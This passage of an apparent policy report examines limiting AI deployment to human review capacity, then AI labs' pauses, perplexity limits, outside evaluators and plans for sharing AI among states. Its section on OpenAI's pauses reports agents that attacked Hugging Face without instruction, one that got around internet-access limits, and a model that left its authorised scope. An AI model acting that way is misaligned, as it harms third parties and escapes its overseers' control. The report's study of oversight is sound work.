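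This argument is convincing for the first few weeks but weakens with time. By June, Anthropic had chosen about 200 organisations but had described its criteria only in general terms. It could have published detailed criteria and let independent experts review its refusals without delaying urgent cases.

Giving the decision to the US government solves only part of the problem. American officials answer to voters and courts, so they have a better claim than a company to decide what is safe for Americans. But they have no mandate from Europeans, and in June they used their power without publishing their reasons. The process Anthropic called for, set out in law, would have improved that decision, but an American law would still leave other countries without a say.

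The shortage of people to repair software also affects who should get access next. Another partner that uses Mythos to search shared open-source code may only add to the maintainers' backlog. A bank or water company that scans its own systems can have its own staff repair much of what it finds, as Claude Security's customers did. The Bundesbank's request was therefore better justified than Washington's refusal suggested, at least for banks with enough engineers to meet FINMA's concern. If Anthropic's forecast is right, other developers will have similar models some time between December 2026 and June 2027, so such organisations have until then to find and repair their flaws.

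## Limiting deployment to what people can oversee

Open-source maintainers cannot patch software flaws as fast as Anthropic reports them. One response is a general rule that companies should deploy AI only as far as people can check what it does and correct its mistakes. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some of their own systems for similar reasons, and by the end of November both were asking for industry-wide limits.

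Finding a mistake does little good if nobody can correct it. If an AI system makes a bad change to a hospital's appointment system, the hospital can reverse it the next day, so a reviewer may look at the change after it goes live. A wrong dose of medicine is much harder to reverse, so somebody has to check the dose before the AI system acts.

### A simple model of review capacity

Suppose an AI system takes N actions a day, a share f of them need review, and reviewers can handle C a day to the required standard. The reviewers can keep up as long as f × N is no larger than C, so the system can take at most C/f actions a day before reviews fall behind.

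The hospital team in the earlier example could review 200 software changes a day. That is also the daily limit on changes if every change needs review (f = 1). If only one in ten needs review, the limit is 2,000. At 3,000 changes a day, 300 would need review and 100 of those would join a queue each day. After 30 days the queue would hold 3,000 changes, or 15 days' work, and it would still be growing.

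The hospital could raise C by hiring more reviewers. It could also lower f by using a filter, which is software that picks out the changes most likely to be faulty. But a filter also makes mistakes. Suppose 1% of changes are faulty and reviewers catch every fault in the changes they review.

| | Cautious filter | Selective filter |
|---|---|---|
| Share of changes sent to reviewers | 10% | 5% |
| Limit on changes a day | 2,000 | 4,000 |
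| Faulty changes a day at that limit | 20 | 40 |
| Share of faults the filter misses | 5% | 10% |
| Faults a day that nobody sees | 1 | 4 |

The selective filter doubles the limit but quadruples the unseen faults. The hospital's records would still look fine, because the reviewers clear everything they receive. To learn what the filter misses, they would have to check some of the changes it lets through. If they spent half their time checking 100 of these changes a day, chosen at random, they would find a missed fault only about once every ten days, and the limit would fall back to 2,000.

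The formula also includes no standard for how good a review has to be. The IAEA sets detection goals for its nuclear inspectors, but AI developers have no agreed equivalent.

### Evidence that output outruns review

Software companies are a good place to test this model because they record who reviewed each change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at one medium-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before merging (accepting) it.

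The researchers used difference-in-differences to compare developers who started using AI with colleagues whose use did not change in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by about 46% at the level of use reached in April 2026. Total output per developer rose by more than that, partly because of changes that affected the whole company.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
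| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21 | 44 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

The company's number of pull requests tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by only half. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many requests to review, and the typical request was longer. Reviewers wrote about as many comments as before and approved many more changes without comment.

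If this had let a lot of bad code through, we would expect the company to undo more of its changes, but the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps many of the changes never needed a human reviewer, in which case f was lower than the company's old habits implied.

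He and colleagues caution that counting reversals misses unnoticed security flaws and code that will be hard to maintain in three years. The company may also have used AI mainly for safer changes. Its generous AI budget and many new projects make it an unusually favourable case, so the gain in output may be smaller elsewhere.

AI-written changes took about 20% longer to merge after their first human review, although they did not go through more rounds of review. By contrast, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code.

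AI developers' public code shows a weaker version of the same trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes with no sign of AI, and the review rate for AI changes was typically about eight percentage points lower. That gap disappears after weighting by contributor, so it may have more to do with which contributors use AI than with how reviewers treat AI changes. The review rate for "fleet operators", the most automated group of contributors, fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

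### OpenAI's pauses

Code review is slow, but its records are easy to read. AI agents that work together for days produce far more material. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. At a minute each, one person would need 29 working weeks to read them.

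According to OpenAI's incident report, the company worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. The attack had ended a week earlier and Hugging Face had already disclosed it, so OpenAI could correct the agents' behaviour only after the harm was done.

OpenAI then held back its models in several ways:

- **August.** It paused the training meant to prepare its latest models for release for two weeks, as Axios reported on 18 August. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.
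- **September.** After an agent in training got around limits on its Internet access, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as any use of them with tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites.
- **Late September.** It shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Reuters attributed this to a Wall Street Journal report.

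Only the last of these restricted public deployment. The pauses in training were also necessary, because an agent can do damage before any customer has used it. A rule that applied only to products on sale would not have covered the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI had said it would resume training when it was confident in additional safeguards. In November it wrote that it had paused "at a real competitive cost", but did not say when the pause ended or what justified ending it. OpenAI alone decided that its oversight was inadequate and, apparently, when that oversight had improved enough.

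### Perplexity as a warning line

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that all developers could use to decide when to stop and check their safeguards. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* recommends perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text.

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Researchers then test it on text it has not seen, and record the probability it gave to each token that came next. They take the natural logarithm of each probability, average the results and drop the minus sign. This gives the log-perplexity, and raising e to that power gives the perplexity.

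Suppose a model gave the right token a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another. The logarithms are about −0.69 and −2.08, so the log-perplexity is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

Pachocki published OpenAI's scores on its internal code and described what its models could do at different levels. The perplexities below follow from his log-perplexities.

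| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Model behind the mathematics results | 0.76 | 2.14 | Solving long-standing problems |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | Unknown, but probably transformative |

The differences look small, but Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities have appeared as the score fell. He also thinks AI could produce a burst of pretraining advances as early as 2027, too fast for monitoring research to keep up. He wants developers to agree on a first limit that none will cross until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he did not propose a figure or date for that limit.

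NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI went further on 30 November, in a statement by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They proposed limits on how far superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people, may exceed human intelligence. The limits could rise as safety techniques and people's own abilities improve. Even a perfectly aligned system, one that wants what people want, might be beyond people's control if it far exceeded their understanding. Developers would also have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold, with perplexity as one of the measures.

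### What perplexity leaves out

OpenAI admits that perplexity does not measure improvements made after pretraining. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores on OpenAI's chart, although they came out almost three years apart. Most of the progress between them came from later training, including training to reason step by step. Under a limit based only on perplexity, GPT-5.2 would have counted as hardly more capable than GPT-4.

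The scores are also hard to compare across companies, which use different test data and divide text into tokens differently. Microsoft could report a comparable score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model because it has access to OpenAI's test data and divides text in the same way. Google and Anthropic would need some other common test. According to PYMNTS, researchers at Google DeepMind objected that a model with a low score is not necessarily accurate. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI progress, suspects that the way OpenAI measured perplexity partly explains the shape of its chart.

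Nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach, since some text is unpredictable. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in the score to bring larger gains in ability as models approach that minimum. Regulators would therefore have to set the later limits closer together without knowing how close they should be.

Even so, some evaluators welcomed the proposal. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural measure to track, and a colleague, writing in a personal capacity, thought it was much better than counting the computing power used in training. Companies are learning to get more from the same computers, so a limit on computing power would become looser every year. Perplexity seems useful as one of several warning signs, along with tests of what the finished model can do.

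### Monitorability as the first test

Developers would stop when they reached a perplexity limit, and OpenAI wants their permission to continue to depend on monitorability. Monitorability is how well people and their tools can tell what a model is doing and why. Developers now rely heavily on reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. OpenAI says models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable, and Pachocki suggests that developers might need a successor to this method before crossing the first limit.

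Monitorability matters because some actions may be too difficult for any reviewer to judge, and adding more reviewers would not help. The simple model leaves out this problem because it assumes that a reviewer with enough time can judge any change. OpenAI has not yet said how well monitoring must work. A usable test would need a numerical threshold, such as the share of planted misbehaviour that monitors must catch, and someone other than the developer to run it.

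People do not always have to be as intelligent as a system to check its work, because a computer can verify some results, such as OpenAI's proof about the Riemann zeta function. But few tasks can be checked this way, and people have to judge much more of the work themselves when an AI system negotiates a contract or reorganises a company's computer security. This difference is a good reason to set different limits for different uses.

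### Anthropic's changed pledge

Companies can already promise to hold back models they can't yet make safe, and Anthropic made such a promise early. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which required stronger safeguards for more dangerous models. Anthropic was to hold back any model it judged too risky until those safeguards were ready.

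In 2023 Anthropic also promised to define each level of risk, with detailed warning signs, before it trained models at the level below. By May 2025 it had released a model at the third level without publishing the warning signs for the fourth. Anthropic replied that it had revised the policy in 2024 and that the current version defined capability thresholds for the fourth level.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is partly reasonable, because a pause by one company may hand the lead to a less careful one. But the new condition makes a pause least likely when competition is closest, which is when companies have the most reason to neglect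 safety.

By September, Anthropic's chief executive had come to favour slowing down. His reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) were that AI was helping to build its own successors and that the Hugging Face attack showed what a more capable group of agents might do. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but he now expected even an extra year or two of safety research to reduce the risk greatly.

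At first this committed Anthropic to very little delay. Mowshowitz quotes its share-sale filing, in which Anthropic told investors that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". In November, however, Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next frontier model from that month to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

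Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to help build a more powerful one, so that researchers can examine it first. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days at first. His company's wait is less than a quarter as long. A longer wait would put Anthropic at a greater disadvantage if its rivals did not have to wait too, but 14 days will help only if researchers can learn enough in that time.

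In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei still rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable. He proposes a law with speed limits on AI that builds AI, along with risk assessments, independent tests and outside evaluators working inside the companies. According to Mathur, regulators could block training or internal use as well as public release. This would let someone other than the developer decide, unlike the two companies' voluntary pauses.

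### Evaluators inside the company

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had voluntarily given six employees of METR, an outside evaluator, office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customers' data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* says that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. OpenAI has promised similar access.

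Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. But Anthropic chose METR, while a bank cannot choose its regulator. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing part of Anthropic's risk report on biological and chemical weapons, has less freedom than METR because it needs the company's approval to publish. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz complains that the companies have not delivered the full employee-like access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

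Evaluators can also check only so much. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He is right if their job is to check everything the company does. They could achieve more by thoroughly testing a few important claims, such as how often monitors miss a dangerous action.

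### Who measures capacity, and whether AI reviewers count

A company that measures its own review capacity has a reason to overstate it, because a higher figure lets it deploy more AI. It can also raise the figure without hiring anyone by letting reviewers approve changes faster. If a report gave only the number of reviews, the silent approvals that He and colleagues counted would look like extra capacity.

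Evaluators could measure a team's review capacity by planting harmless errors and counting how many the reviewers find. Suppose a team finds 90% of them when it reviews 100 changes a day, but only 60% when it reviews 200. If the standard is 90%, the team's capacity is 100 changes a day, even if it records more approvals than that.

The same test could show whether AI reviewers should count. They are already common, and people need some help from AI to review at its speed. But *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study of developers, found no support for the idea that AI review removes the difficulties caused by having more changes to review. Most of the developers used AI to understand a change, and only 13–23% let it write review comments on its own.

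Suppose a human reviewer and an AI reviewer each miss 10% of faults. Together they miss only 1% if their mistakes are independent, but still 10% if they always miss the same faults. An AI reviewer from the same developer as the system it checks may well share that system's weaknesses. It is therefore safer to treat AI reviewers as filters that lower f than to add them to C as if they were more people. People must keep measuring the filters' miss rate.

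### What a limit would cost

Patients could miss out on treatments if AI research slows down. Amodei, who thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. But limits on deployment don't have to be equally strict for every use. Drugs that AI helps discover still have to go through clinical trials, so people have years to check them before they reach patients.

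OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues instead that developers cannot foresee every problem in theory and have to learn by putting systems into use. This is a good reason to start with a small deployment and expand it as reviewers learn what goes wrong, but it doesn't justify expanding faster than they can learn.

It is harder to avoid giving less careful rivals an advantage. Mathur reports Amodei's view that only a few months often separate the leading American companies, so a company that delays by six weeks can lose much of its lead. If all of them accepted the same limit, none would lose ground to the others. Amodei says that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult, so the companies may need the government's help to agree on a limit.

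Governments are not eager to slow down either. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected the idea, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The article also quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which described Amodei's plan as an attempt to curb China's AI development. That charge has some basis, since Amodei also wants to restrict sales of advanced chips to China. A Chinese official could reasonably ask why China should accept a limit from people who intend to stay ahead of it.

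Poorer countries might lose the most from a limit based on the number of reviewers. With the same filter, a country with 50 qualified reviewers could run only a hundredth as much AI work as a country with 5,000, even if its clinics needed the help more. This would be a serious objection to the rule if, as Gabriel and Kasirzadeh hold, everyone has a claim to benefit from advanced technology.

The objection is weaker if the reviewers don't have to come from the country that uses the system. Several countries could share a review centre, or a developer could pay for reviewers as part of its service. Foreign reviewers would need to know the local languages, laws and medical practice, and a government might not want them to decide what is safe for its citizens. Paying to train local reviewers would avoid relying on foreigners, and would cost far less than helping each country build its own AI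 model.

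## Proposals for sharing advanced AI among states

Training local reviewers would help more countries use foreign AI systems safely, but the systems would still belong to companies in a few countries, mainly the United States and China. Other governments could ask for the means to build their own AI, guaranteed access to foreign systems, part of the profits, or a vote on how companies develop the technology. Researchers have drafted several arrangements that would provide some of these, but governments have adopted none.

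### Resources, access or money

Dennis and colleagues consider how sharing could help economic growth, cooperation on safety, and technological self-determination (a country's ability to develop and regulate technology according to its own needs).

Sharing chips, data and skills does the most for self-determination, because a country can then build systems for its own languages, crops and diseases. But each resource is of little use without the others. A country that receives chips needs engineers to use them, and engineers often leave. In 2022, only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India reportedly stayed there.

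Access to finished systems can help growth sooner, since the recipient does not have to develop anything first. It helps less where few people are online, as in sub-Saharan Africa, where only 37% of people used the internet in 2023. Price can also limit access. In January 2025, a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $240 a year, more than a fifth of average income in a low-income country. Companies could charge less in poorer countries, as Netflix does, but customers elsewhere might disguise their location to get the lower price.

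Money is the most flexible of the three, because a government can spend it on AI, roads or schools. But money alone does not give a country technical skill, and rich countries have a poor record of giving. In 2023, only five of 31 wealthy countries exceeded the United Nations (UN) target of spending 0.7% of national income on foreign aid.

Dennis and colleagues list misuse or security risks for sharing resources and access but none for sharing money. They do not rank these options by danger. Publishing the weights of a leading model probably spreads dangerous capability most, because recipients get all of it at once. Chips and training methods come next, since recipients still have to build something with them. Hosted access is safer because the provider keeps control.

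Sharing also affects whether other countries join a race to build advanced AI. Suppose winning would be worth $100 billion to a country, competing costs $10 billion, and it has a 5% chance of winning. Competing would lose it $5 billion on average, so it has no financial reason to join. If the leading country shares technology that raises this chance to 20%, competing becomes worth $10 billion on average. A credible offer of $15 billion to stay out would be worth more to it than competing. Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing can encourage countries to compete, and suggest starting with Internet connections and specialised AI for health or farming, which carry little risk.

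### A company that anyone can invest in

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes letting people, pension funds and governments around the world buy shares in one or more companies that develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Each country's total shareholding might be capped at 20%. The companies would own the model weights. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalise them, impose special punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell.

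Shares could carry different numbers of votes. The table uses Bostrom's illustrative votes per share, with invented numbers of shares.

| Class | Who may hold it | Shares | Votes per share | Part of profits | Part of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Anyone | 1,000 million | 1 | 90.8% | 33.3% |
| B | Citizens of countries that accept rules for responsible AI | 100 million | 10 | 9.1% | 33.3% |
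| C | Founders and other key parties from those countries | 1 million | 1,000 | 0.1% | 33.3% |

Ordinary investors could receive nearly all the profits and still lose every vote. Anthropic's founders likewise hold a majority of the general vote while owning only a small part of the shares.

Bostrom argues that open investment would still be fairer than an American government project. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. Americans make up 4.2% of the world's population. If they shared the project equally and everyone else had nothing, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates a lower coefficient, 0.90 to 0.92, for share ownership worldwide.

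That is a small advantage, and it depends on people owning AGI companies as widely as they own companies in general. This seems doubtful, because founders, employees and a few large technology firms own so much of today's leading developers. Billions of people would own nothing under either arrangement. Bostrom acknowledges this and suggests that charities, public funds or a UN body could buy shares for them.

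The host government could also overrule shareholders on deployment by blocking a release or forbidding exports. If a German pension fund had owned Anthropic shares in June 2026, the American export order would still have denied it the newest models. The host government would also tax profits before shareholders received anything. At the current American corporate rate of 21%, the US Treasury would take $21 billion of a $100 billion taxable profit.

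Bostrom suggests placing data centres in several countries and giving foreign governments cryptographic keys, to discourage the host government from seizing the company. Each government would regularly send a signed message, and the data centres would stop if too few arrived. If nine countries held keys and a shutdown required six of them to withhold their messages, the data centres would run as long as at least four messages arrived. The 1946 atomic plan proposed spreading plants among countries for a similar reason.

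Open investment could start under existing company law, which is its main practical advantage. Bostrom does not expect it to make China abandon its own projects, but he thinks owning part of an American company might make rivals slightly less desperate to win.

### An Intelsat or a CERN for AI

The philosopher William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar proposed in 2025 that governments model an AGI project on Intelsat. If the project followed Intelsat's permanent rules, an organisation of states would own the AGI's weights, as Intelsat owned its satellites. Members would vote and receive income roughly in proportion to their use, and non-member countries could buy the service at the same price.

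These rules would work less well for AI. Rich countries would use the system most, so they would own most of it. Unlike Intelsat, an AGI project would also have to turn away dangerous users, and its largest members would have the most votes on whom to refuse.

Bostrom expects such a project to be slower to set up than a company and to need a great deal of government money. It would not prevent competition either, since the Soviet Union and its allies built a rival to Intelsat. But he thinks countries outside the United States might find an organisation of governments more legitimate than a foreign company, and would have a better chance of keeping their share of the income free of American tax.

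CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, shares control more equally. Each member state has one vote on its council, though richer members pay more. Its founding treaty rules out military work and requires CERN to make its scientific results generally available. In 1993 CERN put the software for the World Wide Web in the public domain, so anyone could build on it.

An AGI laboratory that followed the same rule would have to publish its weights. If the weights were dangerous, it would have to keep them secret and give up the rule that made CERN's work so widely useful. Secrecy would also be hard to maintain. Bostrom asks how a laboratory with staff from all over the world, some perhaps with diplomatic protection, could prevent espionage.

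Cost is another obstacle. CERN spends a little over a billion Swiss francs a year, a small fraction of what Anthropic alone plans to spend. A smaller laboratory could build specialised medical models or test other developers' systems, and could safely publish much of that work. It would resemble CERN, but would give its members no control over the most powerful models.

### A treaty to cap training

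Governments could also agree to ban building the most powerful models for now. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) drafted a treaty that limits the number of arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a model.

Under the treaty, governments would ban models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations. Developers of models trained with between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ operations would have to show that they followed safety rules, which might include outside audits and information security. Members would review the cap at least once a year and expect to lower it as training became more efficient. A new international agency would enforce the treaty and study how to control powerful AI. It could lift the cap if it found compelling evidence that people could build human-level AI safely.

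The cap was already strict in 2023. Outside researchers estimate that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, twenty times the cap. The draft bans possession and use as well as training, so a literal reading would have required OpenAI to delete a model that millions of people were using.

Inspectors would also have to watch fairly small groups of chips. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, 1,000 Nvidia H100s would reach the cap of 10²⁴ operations in about 29 days, and 16 would take about five years. This helps explain why a newer draft, published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, would require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. It keeps the cap at 10²⁴ but, unlike Miotti's draft, is meant to preserve access to current AI applications.

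Miotti's treaty is much less specific about sharing. In its one-sentence article on benefits, governments promise to work in good faith on "effective measures" to distribute the benefits globally. The article sets no amount, recipient or deadline, so a poor country that signed would accept an immediate ban in return for later negotiations.

| Design | Who owns the weights | Who votes | Who may deploy | Who is paid |
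|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open investment | One or more companies | Shareholders, by class of share | The company, unless a government forbids it | Shareholders, after the host country's tax |
| Intelsat model | An organisation of states | Members, mainly by use | Users the board accepts | Members, in proportion to use |
| CERN model | A joint laboratory, unless it publishes them | Member states, one vote each | Members, or everyone after publication | Nobody by default; the benefit is the research |
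| Compute cap | Developers, below the cap | Still to be negotiated | Anyone below the cap, with safeguards above 10²¹ | Nobody, until members agree on measures |

### Access in exchange for limits

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offered civilian nuclear technology to countries that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. Dennis and colleagues describe a similar bargain for AI, in which a country accepts safety rules or limits on its own AI development in return for money or access to the technology.

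A country that gives up its own laboratory in exchange for shared AI would have to believe that the benefits will continue. Once the laboratory closes, the engineers leave and the country may need years to rebuild, whereas a provider can withdraw hosted access in an evening, as Anthropic did in June 2026. Handing over the weights would solve this problem, which makes it the most convincing offer, but it is also the most dangerous because the provider could not get them back if the recipient broke its promises.

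A promise of money is also worth less if the recipient doubts it will be kept. Suppose a government offers $1 billion a year for ten years, starting today. If the recipient thinks there is a 20% chance each year that the payments will stop for good, it can expect only about $4.5 billion of the $10 billion. A single payment of that amount now would be worth as much to it, even before counting interest. The provider could instead put the money in escrow, where a third party holds it and releases it as long as both sides comply.

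Other arrangements could reduce the recipient's risk without releasing a dangerous model. A provider could transfer the weights of an older or specialised model, or place chips in the recipient's territory. The two sides could also begin with small steps that either can undo. A neutral organisation could play a role like that of the IAEA's fuel bank, keeping a copy of a model and running it for countries whose supplier had cut them off for political reasons. It would need its own chips and regular updates, and the extra copy would increase the risk of theft.

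These proposals help little if one country gets so far ahead that it can break its promises without consequences. A generous bargain could also encourage a country to start an AI programme so that others will pay it to stop. The provider also needs assurance that recipients will keep to the terms. Dennis and colleagues discuss checking this by monitoring cloud computing or building controls into chips, but such checks would limit the independence that many recipients want.

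### The United Nations, Washington and Beijing

The UN has created forums for discussing AI, but it has no power to make anyone share the technology. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both can inform governments but not bind them.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI to help developing countries pay for skills, data and computing power. In February 2026 he named a target of $3 billion in voluntary contributions. A UN advisory body had also recommended a network of centres to give developing countries training, expertise and computing power.

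Donors have committed some money outside these plans. Dennis and colleagues mention £80 million that Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and African partners announced in 2023 for AI projects in Africa, and a separate American pledge of $100 million. These sums could pay for useful projects but not for a leading AI model.

Interest grew quickly in 2026, after AI agents attacked websites without being instructed to. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, told Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation* that 135 countries mentioned AI in their General Assembly speeches that September, up from nearly 50 a year earlier. HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* reports that 32 states and the European Commission had signed a call by Norway and Finland for control of frontier AI models.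 Seventeen states and ten AI developers supported another call, from a summit hosted by France's President Macron.

In late November, Guterres and Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. The summit left out military uses, and its organisers expected pledges but planned no negotiated agreement. Guterres proposed a framework to help countries build their own safety institutions, which Gill said was neither a treaty nor a regulation. Gill also said that high-income countries have 500 teams to respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. According to WAM's *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026), the UN's scientific panel held its second meeting alongside the summit.

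The United States sent a senior diplomat to Bridgetown but has opposed international control of AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the country rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI". The administration prefers to export American chips, models and software to its partners.

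China has been more supportive of international institutions. It named shared benefits as a principle of its Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai. Chinese companies also publish the weights of many of their models, so foreign users can keep them even if relations with China worsen. However, neither the initiative nor the proposal committed China to share its most advanced systems or to let other countries vote on how it uses them.

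### Open models as digital public goods

Publishing a model's weights does not guarantee that people can use them. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem for the United Nations University, with funding from the Asian Development Bank. It uses "digital public goods" to mean open software, data, content or AI systems that meet a standard requiring them to have an open licence, protect privacy, avoid harm by design and support the UN's development goals.

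Few if any AI systems have qualified. The university's rector writes in a foreword to the study that none has formal recognition, while Stinckwich and colleagues refer to "very few" tentative approvals. The standard originally dealt mainly with ordinary software, and an assessor can tell fairly well what that does by reading its code. With AI, an assessor also needs to know about the weights and training data, and the data may be confidential or belong to somebody else. Much of the harm also depends on how people use or modify the system after its release, which an assessor cannot see beforehand.

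Stinckwich and colleagues interviewed experts and surveyed 37 people, too few to represent world opinion. Participants from countries less prepared for AI put relatively more weight on free access, local languages and training. The study therefore recommends that funders support public computing power, local-language data and local teams that can test AI systems. It also recommends rating openness by degree instead of passing or failing a system, and continuing to check systems after approval.

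Full openness would be more suitable for a model that identifies crop diseases than for a leading general-purpose model. The crop disease model could do a great deal of good with little risk if farmers can use it in their own language. Openness could make the general-purpose model much more dangerous, and few poor countries have the computers to run it.

### Who has something to offer

Critics fear that benefit sharing would entrench American and Chinese dominance. A supplier might forbid recipients to develop competing models, or require them to use its own cloud service. Dennis and colleagues suggest that a leading state could even restrict technology that would otherwise have spread through the market, then demand concessions for easing the restriction. A compute cap could also entrench the leaders if it let them keep the models they had already trained, much as nuclear-armed states have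 kept their advantage under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Dependence on foreign AI is a real danger, but a poor country that could not build a substitute would not become independent by refusing it. It would do better to ask for several suppliers, some models it can run itself, and help training its own engineers.

It is hard to explain why the leading states would agree to share much advanced AI. They will probably be least willing when AI is most important to their security. But they need help from some other countries. The United States has relied on the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to help limit China's access to advanced chips, and could offer them AI in return for continued help. A country with no chip industry and few AI researchers has much less to trade. Strategic bargains may therefore favour countries that are already rich, while the moral claim that Gabriel and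 Kasirzadeh defend is strongest for the poorest.

Pooling all the leading AI work in one organisation could also create a new danger, because whoever gained control of it would face no competitor. Bostrom thinks that a company and its host government could restrain each other, and that several companies would disperse power further. But competition would make it harder for any of them to pause for safety.

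Miotti's agency would have a similar conflict, because it would study very powerful AI while deciding what everyone else may build. Requiring several countries to approve its research could stop one government from taking over, but a majority could still use the agency against the other members. Countries outside the treaty would have no vote.
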